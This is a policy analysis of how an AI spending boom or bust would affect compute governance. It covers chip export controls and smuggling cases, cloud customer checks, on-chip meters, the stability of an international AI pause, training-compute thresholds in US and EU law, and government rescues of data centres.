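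Revenue would have to grow very fast to keep up with the cost of training. If the largest training runs use five times as much compute each year, and a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, each year's largest run costs about 3.4 times as much as the last. Over several years, that favours companies with large incomes from other businesses. Optimistic investors could keep more labs competing for a while, because they can fund a lab long before it covers its costs.

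An overshoot could therefore be most crowded early on, with many labs spending heavily in the hope of being among the few that last. If investors also expected a larger prize, even a fixed number of labs would race harder, as they do in Gan's case when the prize triples. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra money also does the most harm at this stage, because firms in a crowded race use it in ways that raise the risk. The same money could make AI safer once rising costs had left only a few labs, if those labs spent enough of it on precautions.

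## Would controls on chips and data centres get stronger or weaker?

A bust would weaken controls that rely on sellers turning customers away, because sellers would need the money. A spending overshoot would give chip makers more power to set terms, but it would shorten how long an international pause on AI development could last.

Compute governance means using chips, data centres and compute counts as points at which to monitor or restrict AI development. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make this possible:

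- Compute is detectable. At 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, a site with 500,000 chips draws a gigawatt, which is hard to hide.
- It is excludable. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but it can't take back a published training method.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one calculates.
- A few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

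Growth makes the largest sites easier to see, but smaller sites can also be dangerous. A group of 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips draws about 10 megawatts, no more than many factories, and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in eight and a half months. In a bust, lenders could have many repossessed groups of that size to sell.

### Export rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, and has both loosened and tightened them in 2026.

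In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the agency would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies even outside China. Data centres that already held unlicensed chips could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

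Chinese companies that were not allowed to import certain chips could still rent them abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

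The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s or 340 B200s. A Chinese company that rented 760 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in five months, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it ten years. The company could still spread its inference over many data centres, as long as their operators did not link them.

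The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is headquartered in the United States. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

The same rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. That system had included controls on exporting the trained weights of some AI models. A failing American lab could therefore sell its weights abroad without a licence under that system, although the government could still review a foreign takeover of the company.

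### Chips that reached China anyway

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced three routes for chips into China. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of larger contracts. Traders sent 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The third route was Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, also reported on the university purchases in November.

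Criminal cases involve larger sums. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that American prosecutors have charged eleven people since November 2025, in four cases involving about $974 million of chips and servers. In the largest case, prosecutors say that a firm in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers and sent $510 million of them on to China. Another case involved about 7,000 chips, which The Wire China notes is small compared with the hundreds of thousands that leading AI companies use.

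At $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $974 million buys about 24,000 chips. That is 0.15% of the 16.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship in 2026. Undetected smuggling could be many times larger. If half of Megaspeed's imports had reached China, that half would be worth more than twice as much as the hardware in all four cases.

The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed in November that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation over chip exports, but nobody has established that it broke the rules. According to the departments' timeline in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Commerce began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia barred sales to Megaspeed in June. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron,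 2026) reports that Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into suspected false declarations about server purchases.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's intervention stopped the Commerce investigation. But the departments said in a joint statement that the Justice Department took over after agents had inspected Megaspeed's premises. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports about the company.

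CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. This ownership could give China access to the chips, but the finding doesn't show that any chips left the United States.

All of this happened during a boom, which should have favoured careful checks because a chip maker with a waiting list loses little by refusing a doubtful customer. The rules became stricter because of the scandal behind Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, which included a reported affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A bust would therefore not necessarily loosen the rules if politicians were angry enough.

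### Distressed sellers and hungry chip makers

No large forced sale has yet tested the export rules. Suppose a lender seizes 20,000 chips from a bankrupt neocloud in Malaysia. A well-known cloud company offers $10,000 a chip, and an unknown broker offers $13,000. Choosing the well-known company would cost the lender $60 million, and the lender may have no staff who understand export rules.

The November rule helps here because it also covers later transfers abroad, whoever holds the chips. The lender would need a licence if it knew that the buyer planned to serve Chinese companies above the limit. But brokers use shell companies to hide such plans from sellers. Sales within the United States are another gap, since they are not normally exports.

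Weak demand would also give chip makers a strong reason to press the government for more licences to sell to China. Nvidia now has American buyers for nearly everything it can make, so losing a Chinese order costs it little. That would change if it had unsold chips. Officials also have more room to agree now that they review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

The chip factories would face a similar temptation. The November rule makes it harder for them to treat an unfamiliar designer's advanced chip as exempt from the strictest controls. A factory running at half capacity needs the work, so it would find that designer harder to turn away than a factory with a full order book would.

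In an overshoot, more chips could leak to China, and inspectors would have more shipments to examine. If 0.15% of chips leaked in 2027, when JPMorgan expects shipments of 23.3 million, the number leaked would rise from 24,000 to 35,000. Over time, high prices would also help new chip makers raise money, including in China, which could make the supply chain less concentrated.

### Who checks the customer?

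Cloud companies can check who rents their chips, much as banks check who opens an account. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule partly fills the gap. Data centres must now investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

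A determined customer can split its order among several providers so that none of them sees anything unusual. Ansari describes a partial remedy, in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning as the total nears a legal limit. The provider need not look at the customer's data or code. However, the warnings would catch a split order only if providers shared their totals.

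Spare capacity makes it more expensive for cloud providers to check their customers. A neocloud with 10,000 idle chips and a tenant willing to pay $1 per chip per hour loses $240,000 in revenue for each day it spends on checks, or about $1.7 million in a week. In late 2026, by contrast, many neoclouds could fill the same chips with another tenant almost at once. Some AI start-ups have also tried subletting their capacity, which adds users the provider may never have checked.

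A bust could also strengthen controls a little. If a few large companies bought up hundreds of neoclouds, a customer would have fewer providers to split an order between, and regulators would have fewer companies to supervise.

### Keeping a register of large clusters

Biden's order also told companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second if fast links connected the chips. About 100,000 H100s, or 44,000 B200s, reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The requirement ended with the order. According to Ansari, even while it applied, the government had no independent way to verify the numbers companies reported.

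Officials could check a register against other evidence. Electricity companies already meter large sites, and satellites can detect their heat. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to disguise their work. Weather simulations can look similar to AI training when judged by power use alone, and researchers have not published error rates for identifying training that way.

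In an overshoot, more sites would pass any fixed reporting threshold, and most would run close to full power. In a bust, inspectors could learn less from power use. If a site built for a gigawatt drew 300 megawatts, its owner might have sold most of the chips or switched them off.

A register compiled before a slowdown would be particularly valuable during one. If it included chip serial numbers, inspectors could compare them with the chips still on site and ask the owner where the rest had gone. Inspectors would have trouble compiling those serial numbers after the owner went bankrupt and its staff left.

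### Meters inside chips

A chip could also record how much it calculates, or stop working when a licence runs out. H100s already count their operations, but those counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's internal software can probably interfere with them.

Ansari compares two sturdier designs. One spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which deducts from a usage allowance and can disable essential functions. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other design puts the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This design is easier to protect physically, but one successful attack could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

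Neither design exists as a working product. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. The second stage depends heavily on spending, because old chips would not have meters. The table shows shares of total computing power, assuming that every new chip has a meter from some date and that no old chips fail.

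| Yearly growth of the world's compute | Share with meters after two years | Time until 90% has meters |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 89% | 2.1 years |
| 2× | 75% | 3.3 years |
| 1.4× | 49% | 6.8 years |
| 1.1×, after a bust | 17% | 24 years |

If 9% of the old chips failed each year, the last figure would fall to about 12 years. Even then, anyone who wanted to avoid a meter could buy used chips for most of that time. A chip maker with weak sales would also resist adding a feature its customers disliked, whereas during a shortage buyers have little choice but to accept it.

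### How long would a pause hold?

An international pause on frontier AI would use most of these tools together. Plan A, a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. In the meantime, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and AI training happens only in data centres the inspectors audit.

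Gan uses his takeoff model to examine how long two rivals would keep such an agreement. One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If only the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

If both countries pause their research, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep receiving chips, and in the main example their compute doubles every six months. The later in the pause the follower secretly restarts its research, the more compute it has and the faster it catches up. The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own research before the follower catches up.

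Inspections can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer in time. If p is the chance that the rival finds out in time, cheating is worth:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

This equals 2.5 when p is about 32%, so any higher chance of discovery makes honesty the better choice.

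Suppose inspectors would discover a breach at an average rate of m times a month, and the leader has w months to respond. The chance of discovering the breach in time is 1 − e^(−m × w), which reaches 32% when m × w = 0.383. If w halves, m has to double to keep the same chance.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, in the same units. Neither country will accept a loss greater than 1.5, its gain from mutual restraint compared with a race, so m can be at most 0.0556. The response time must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

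| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying (limit 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the countries no longer gain enough to justify the cost of inspections. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and that point moves to month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections moves it to month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned three-year pause remains that a country that cheated could not catch up before the pause ended. If the cost doubles, the countries never agree.

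Most of these inputs are assumptions. The follower's lag and catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control. He also assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, however long the pause has lasted. If that time shrinks as compute grows, the main date can move earlier, to month 12.4. If restarting research after discovering a breach takes two months, the date would move to month 10.9.

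The deterrence is also weak because a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery in time, so the agreement relies on governments making the calculation correctly. The values in the game imply milder risks than Gan's takeoff scenario. When he uses the scenario's own risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach.

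### Slower chips, longer agreements

Faster compute growth makes the agreement fail sooner. Gan finds that if compute doubles every three months (16-fold growth a year), the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. His equations also give dates for other growth rates if the takeoff length, the follower's lag and its initial catch-up time stay the same. The table includes a second case in which the two countries are equally capable and a cheat needs a 12-month head start to win.

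| Yearly growth of compute | Last workable month, follower six months behind | Last workable month, equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (a flat budget) | About 69 | About 42 |
| 2× | About 35 | About 22 |
| 4× (Gan's example) | 18.9 | 12.4 |
| 8× | About 14 | About 9 |
| 16× | 10.9 | About 8 |

The longer dates apply only if the pause lasts that long. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so in this example it could run its full length only if compute grew about as slowly as it does on a flat budget. The comparison is loose because Plan A's pause would start at a higher level of capability than the pause in Gan's model.

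Fourfold growth may be slightly too fast as a starting point. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI's compute stock grows 2.2-fold a year. If that figure refers to the stock's dollar value, and each dollar buys 49% more compute every year, its computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. A pause would probably slow growth further, since investors would have less reason to pay for frontier training. That slower growth would lengthen the agreement, but Gan's model leaves it out.

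A bust could undo part of the benefit by making inspections harder. If thousands of chips passed from bankrupt neoclouds to unknown buyers, inspectors would have to search for small sites as well as audit large ones. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, a rise of about a third in the cost of monitoring is enough to move the last workable date from month 35 to month 18.9.

Export controls can also give the leader more time, but in Gan's example preventing copying works better. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate at which it copies the leader's methods lengthens it to 14.9. Copying matters more because the follower depends mostly on it at first. A rival with more compute of its own would depend on it less.

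### What to build before a bust

A register of large data centres and the chips in them would be useful in both scenarios, and owners can compile it most easily while they are solvent. A legal duty that stays with a chip when it changes hands abroad would also be useful in both, although officials would have to enforce it against lenders and brokers as well as chip makers. Protection against theft of models and methods does not depend on the price of chips, but a lab short of money could cut its security staff.

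Controls built into chips depend most on continued growth. Governments that want them need to settle the design before the next large wave of orders, because chips sold without them could remain in use for years. Voluntary customer checks also depend on growth, since a company loses little by turning away a customer only when others are waiting. A bust would give governments more time to respond to a breach of an international pause, provided they still knew where the chips were.

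## Where should training-compute thresholds be set?

A training-compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal requirements apply to a model or its developer. It should start low, carry light requirements and be adjustable in both directions, because no fixed number works for long. If spending falls short, most progress comes from better methods, which training compute doesn't measure. If spending overshoots, the same threshold soon covers far more developers than lawmakers intended.

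### The thresholds in December 2026

President Biden's 2023 executive order set the first training-compute threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. That threshold lapsed with the order, but several legislatures have since adopted or proposed their own.

| Law | Status | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
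| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California's | Similar to California's, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents | Written into the statute |
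| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties depend on revenue and spending | Publish a report on each model; larger developers also need audits | Commerce Department, upwards only |

The EU also has a lower tier, which starts at 10²³ FLOP. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, explains that developers in this tier must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. EU regulators can also designate individual models below 10²⁵ FLOP as upper-tier.

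California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). Its revenue test counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York adopted the same test in March 2026, replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer. The state also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which requires outside evaluations.

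It is unclear how many companies the 10²⁶ threshold covers. CSIS reports that Epoch AI's database listed three models above it in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that SB 53 applies to five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, none of which developed any of those three models. Labs rarely publish their training compute, and regulators can't verify the figures they do report.

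Congress has not replaced Biden's order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would require every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report on each new model. A developer would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit if, over 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A licensed outside body would continuously assess any developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill would override the matching parts of the three state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

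A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### A cheap first filter

These laws are meant to prevent rare but very large harms. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) addresses models that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Testing every AI model for such dangers would be expensive, and nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer can estimate its training compute before the run begins.

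*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using training compute only as an initial filter, then testing what a model can do to decide whether it needs extra safeguards. Ideally, regulators would limit the risk itself, as American aviation regulators do when they allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for that.

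A training-compute threshold can burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless, or miss dangerous models that needed less compute. LawAI warns that a single threshold may do both.

The harm from wrongly including a developer depends on what developers above the threshold must do. Publishing a report is a small burden. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers above the threshold need a regulator's permission before they start training and a certificate before release. Under those rules, a wrongly included developer could lose months. The threshold for reporting can therefore be much lower than the threshold for needing permission to train.

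### Three years of slow or fast growth

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute are just becoming dangerous. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year. After three years, developers can reach the same capability with 1/27 of the compute, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

The largest training run starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the threshold. If spending falls short and the largest run grows only 1.5-fold a year, it uses 3.4 times as much raw compute after three years. Its effective compute, which also counts a 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, is 91 times as high. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, raw compute rises 125-fold over the same period and effective compute 3,375-fold.

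The table compares three policies: leaving the threshold alone, keeping it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and lowering it threefold a year to match efficiency gains. For each policy, it shows the effective compute of the strongest model that falls below the threshold, counting a model at the original threshold as 1.

| After three years | Fixed | Tenth of the largest run | Falling with efficiency |
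|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, slow growth | 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold, fast growth | 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Strongest model that escapes, slow growth | 27 | 91 | 1 |
| Strongest model that escapes, fast growth | 27 | 3,375 | 1 |
| Smallest run caught, slow growth | 3% of the largest | 10% | 0.1% |
| Smallest run caught, fast growth | 0.08% of the largest | 10% | 0.003% |

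The fixed training-compute threshold does not cover equally strong models whether AI spending slows or booms, but many more developers would have to comply in a boom, including companies with less than a thousandth of the leader's compute.

In a slowdown, the larger problem is that a training-compute threshold doesn't measure improvements in methods. These improvements account for 73% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, compared with 41% when spending grows fast. If the shortage of compute also slowed research, so that efficiency only doubled each year, the share would still be 63%.

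A rising threshold keeps the number of regulated developers manageable, but it exempts models far more capable than the ones that first worried the regulator. That makes sense if models are dangerous mainly when they are ahead of everyone's defences. For example, banks could use today's best model to find and fix flaws in their software, so that an equally good model would do them little harm in three years. A rising threshold makes less sense for biological weapons, where defence is harder.

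The falling threshold still covers the dangerous capability, but it also covers a growing number of potential developers. At November's list price for H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $272 million. If a dollar then buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP will cost less than $4 million after three years. Universities and ordinary software companies could afford that, and a regulator would struggle to supervise them all.

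### A forecast from 2024

*Certified Safe* forecast that the cost of reaching the threshold capability would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. That is about a 3.5-fold fall each year for four years, which would put the cost at roughly $12 million in 2026.

If better methods have tripled training efficiency each year, the capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 now takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs $30 million at November's list price. The actual cost is probably higher because the chip shortage has kept rental prices high.

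Whether the forecast comes true now depends on spending. After two more years of efficiency gains, the cost would be $3.4 million if GPU rents stayed the same, $1.7 million if compute per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, or about $860,000 if a bust cut the rent of an H100 to $1 an hour.

Another forecast covered only the price of compute. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) projected that the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026). The article says the forecast came true because Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10²⁶ FLOP for a few tens of millions of dollars. But a developer paying November 2026 list prices would pay several times as much for the same compute.

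These swings matter for laws that set thresholds in dollars. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and an early version of the RAISE Act covered models only if training them took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost at least $100 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would meet the cost threshold at November's list price. After a bust, the same run might cost $69 million, and the model would not be covered even though it would be just as capable.

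### How capability grows below the threshold

Developers can also raise a model's capabilities without using much more training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this.

| Method | How it works | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains a finished model further on selected data | A measurable gain once fine-tuning reaches about 14% of the original compute |
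| Reuse, including distillation | A new model learns from an existing one | Saves up to about 10-fold |
| Expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model and continues training | Saves 20–76% |
| Extra inference | The finished model does more calculation on each task | 100 to 1,000 times as much inference can replace about 99% of training compute |

They caution that most of these numbers come from experiments designed for other purposes. The savings may also overlap, so a developer can't simply multiply them.

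Lawmakers can cover fine-tuning by counting its compute toward the threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does. Distillation is harder to cover because a company can train a new model on answers from a rival's much larger one. The bill counts the compute used to train the new model but doesn't mention the compute used to train the rival's. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models down to a cost of $5 million, but the state removed that provision. CSIS thinks that a rule naming one technique wouldn't cover the next one developed.

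Extra inference is the hardest to count. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests a rule of thumb that increasing inference tenfold has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about five. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the American thresholds.

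Two things limit this. Many techniques stop helping after a certain amount of inference, although OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model. The other limit is cost, since 10,000 times as much inference raises the price of a one-cent answer to $100. That is too much for a chatbot, but someone looking for a single flaw in a bank's software might pay it.

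A bust would weaken the second limit. If the rent of an H100 fell from $3.92 to $1 an hour, the same money would buy 3.9 times as much inference, which by Ord's rule is equivalent to about 2.6 times as much training compute. Every model below the threshold would become somewhat more dangerous when used by someone with a fixed budget, even if developers trained nothing new.

A law could count inference as well as training, but then the same model would be legal for one user and restricted for another, depending on how much inference each used. Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. This would cover more of these models but would complicate the rule.

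Regulators could also supervise the companies that run models for customers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while it is in use. Fifteen of them already have a basis in commercial technology, but none would be adequate against a government that ran the models itself. Customers who use models are also harder to check than customers who train them, because a cloud company sees a few large training jobs but huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. People who run open-weight models on their own chips avoid such checks, and a bust would make those chips cheaper. Ansari concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful for choosing which models to examine but can't govern what happens afterwards.

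### Which triggers would a bust distort?

Laws could use several other triggers, alone or together with compute. Each depends on spending in its own way.

| Trigger | Likely distortion in a bust | Likely distortion in an overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest run | The threshold stalls while methods improve | It rises so fast that dangerous models escape |
| Capability tests | Testers lose money and staff | Too many new models to test |
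| Company revenue | Struggling labs drop out of the law | Well-funded labs without sales escape |
| Company spending | Cheap chips let the same project escape | Higher chip prices pull in smaller projects |

A threshold tied to the largest training run requires someone to know how large that run was. It also needs a rule for when the leading lab fails. If the threshold stayed at a tenth of a bankrupt lab's record run, none of the surviving labs might reach it. Using the largest run of the past two years would solve this, because the threshold would fall if the industry's training runs shrank.

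Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger than training compute does. American officials took an interest in Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 because it could find software flaws by itself, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 combined the two approaches. It covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to do as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Such a compute threshold falls automatically as training methods improve. But developers would have to predict benchmark scores before training, and a lab close to bankruptcy would have a strong reason to predict low ones.

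The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. A company's duties would then cover all its work, including models it uses only internally. CNAS expected rising training costs to leave a few companies dominating the frontier, which would make company-level regulation easier. But this approach could miss a small company with an efficient training method. In vetoing SB 1047, California's governor warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

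The biggest labs would still meet the $500 million revenue test in a bust. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, would have to lose 99% of its sales to fall below it. A smaller lab could fall below it after one bad year, perhaps just when it was most tempted to cut spending on safety. In an overshoot, investors may fund a lab for years before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers apply only to labs that meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so a lab that had spent $5 billion but earned nothing would avoid the audit.

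A spending test avoids that gap but depends on the price of chips. By Denain and Wu's figures, a developer with a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would spend $1.2 billion to $2.7 billion on research and development compute at November's list price, which is enough for the FRONTIER Act's second tier. At $1 an hour, it would spend at most $690 million. A bust would therefore free the same project from the audit, unless salaries and other costs made up the difference. But the bill counts spending over 36 months, so a lab that spent heavily before the bust would stay covered for some time afterward.

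Another gap appears when a lab goes bankrupt. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or started to. Read literally, this definition leaves out a company that buys a failed lab's weights and only runs the model. Lawmakers could close the gap by transferring the duties to whoever acquires the weights.

### Who can move the threshold, and how fast?

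The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and the AI Act requires it to consider better methods and more efficient hardware. But according to Ansari, the act sets no formula for doing so.

California's procedure is slower. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, but the legislature has to pass them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general make adjustments, but lawmakers removed that power to reduce opposition (California Assembly). LawAI had predicted that the state's AI laws would end up without provisions for updating them if nobody championed those provisions.

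The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years, and a new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If efficiency tripled annually, the effective compute of a model just below the threshold would rise almost 16-fold over those two and a half years. The bill also requires the Commerce Department to take better methods into account but allows it only to raise the threshold. That suits an overshoot, but in a slowdown, when better methods drive most of the progress, the department might need to lower the threshold.

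One way to choose a starting threshold is to estimate the training compute of the models that first worried their developers. In 2025, several developers became worried about biological weapons. If their models took about 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a guess that the labs have not confirmed, the same capability would take 10²⁵ FLOP by the second half of 2027. A new model with that capability could already fall below the American thresholds in 2026, and would start to fall below the EU's in late 2027. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, which would exempt more developers but lose the extra time that the lower threshold provides.

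A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore a better starting point for light duties such as reporting and basic tests. A run of that size costs $27 million at November's list price and would cost $7 million at $1 an hour, so few small organisations would have to comply at first. Regulators could then lower the threshold as methods improve, as long as they could supervise all the developers it covered. They would also need a power like the EU's to designate individual models below the threshold, since distillation and extra inference can quickly make a small model dangerous.

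Heavier duties, such as continuous outside checks, are better applied to companies than to individual models. Spending over several years is the most stable test of which companies should have these duties, provided that the test doesn't also require revenue and that regulators adjust the spending amount for the price of compute. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" in the FRONTIER Act's update clause would let the Commerce Department lower the training-compute threshold in a slowdown as well as raise it in a boom.

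## Would governments rescue overbuilt data centres, and on what terms?

The American government would probably support overbuilt data centres indirectly, through energy loans, tax breaks and looser rules, before it gave money to a failing AI company. It already provides some of this indirect support. A direct rescue would give officials a chance to demand safety measures, but in past rescues, officials in a hurry got few concessions from companies.

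### Five forms of help

| Form | How it works | What the public could lose | Room for safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | The government repays lenders if the data centre's owner can't | The guaranteed sum, minus whatever the site sells for | Large before signing, small afterwards |
| Equity stake | The government buys shares | The price of the shares | Lasting, if the shares carry votes |
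| Purchase commitment | The government promises to rent capacity or buy chips | Money spent on compute it doesn't need | Large, because a customer can set terms |
| Tax credit | Companies deduct part of their building costs from their tax bills | Revenue, even from companies that would have built anyway | Small, since every company that qualifies can claim |
| Relaxed rules | A regulator narrows or waives a requirement | Nothing at first, but losses may follow | Usually none |

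In *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (1992), the American tax law scholar Cheryl Block distinguished overt bailouts, such as a loan guarantee that Congress votes for, from covert ones. Covert bailouts reach the company through the tax code or a lenient regulator, so the public has trouble seeing what they cost.

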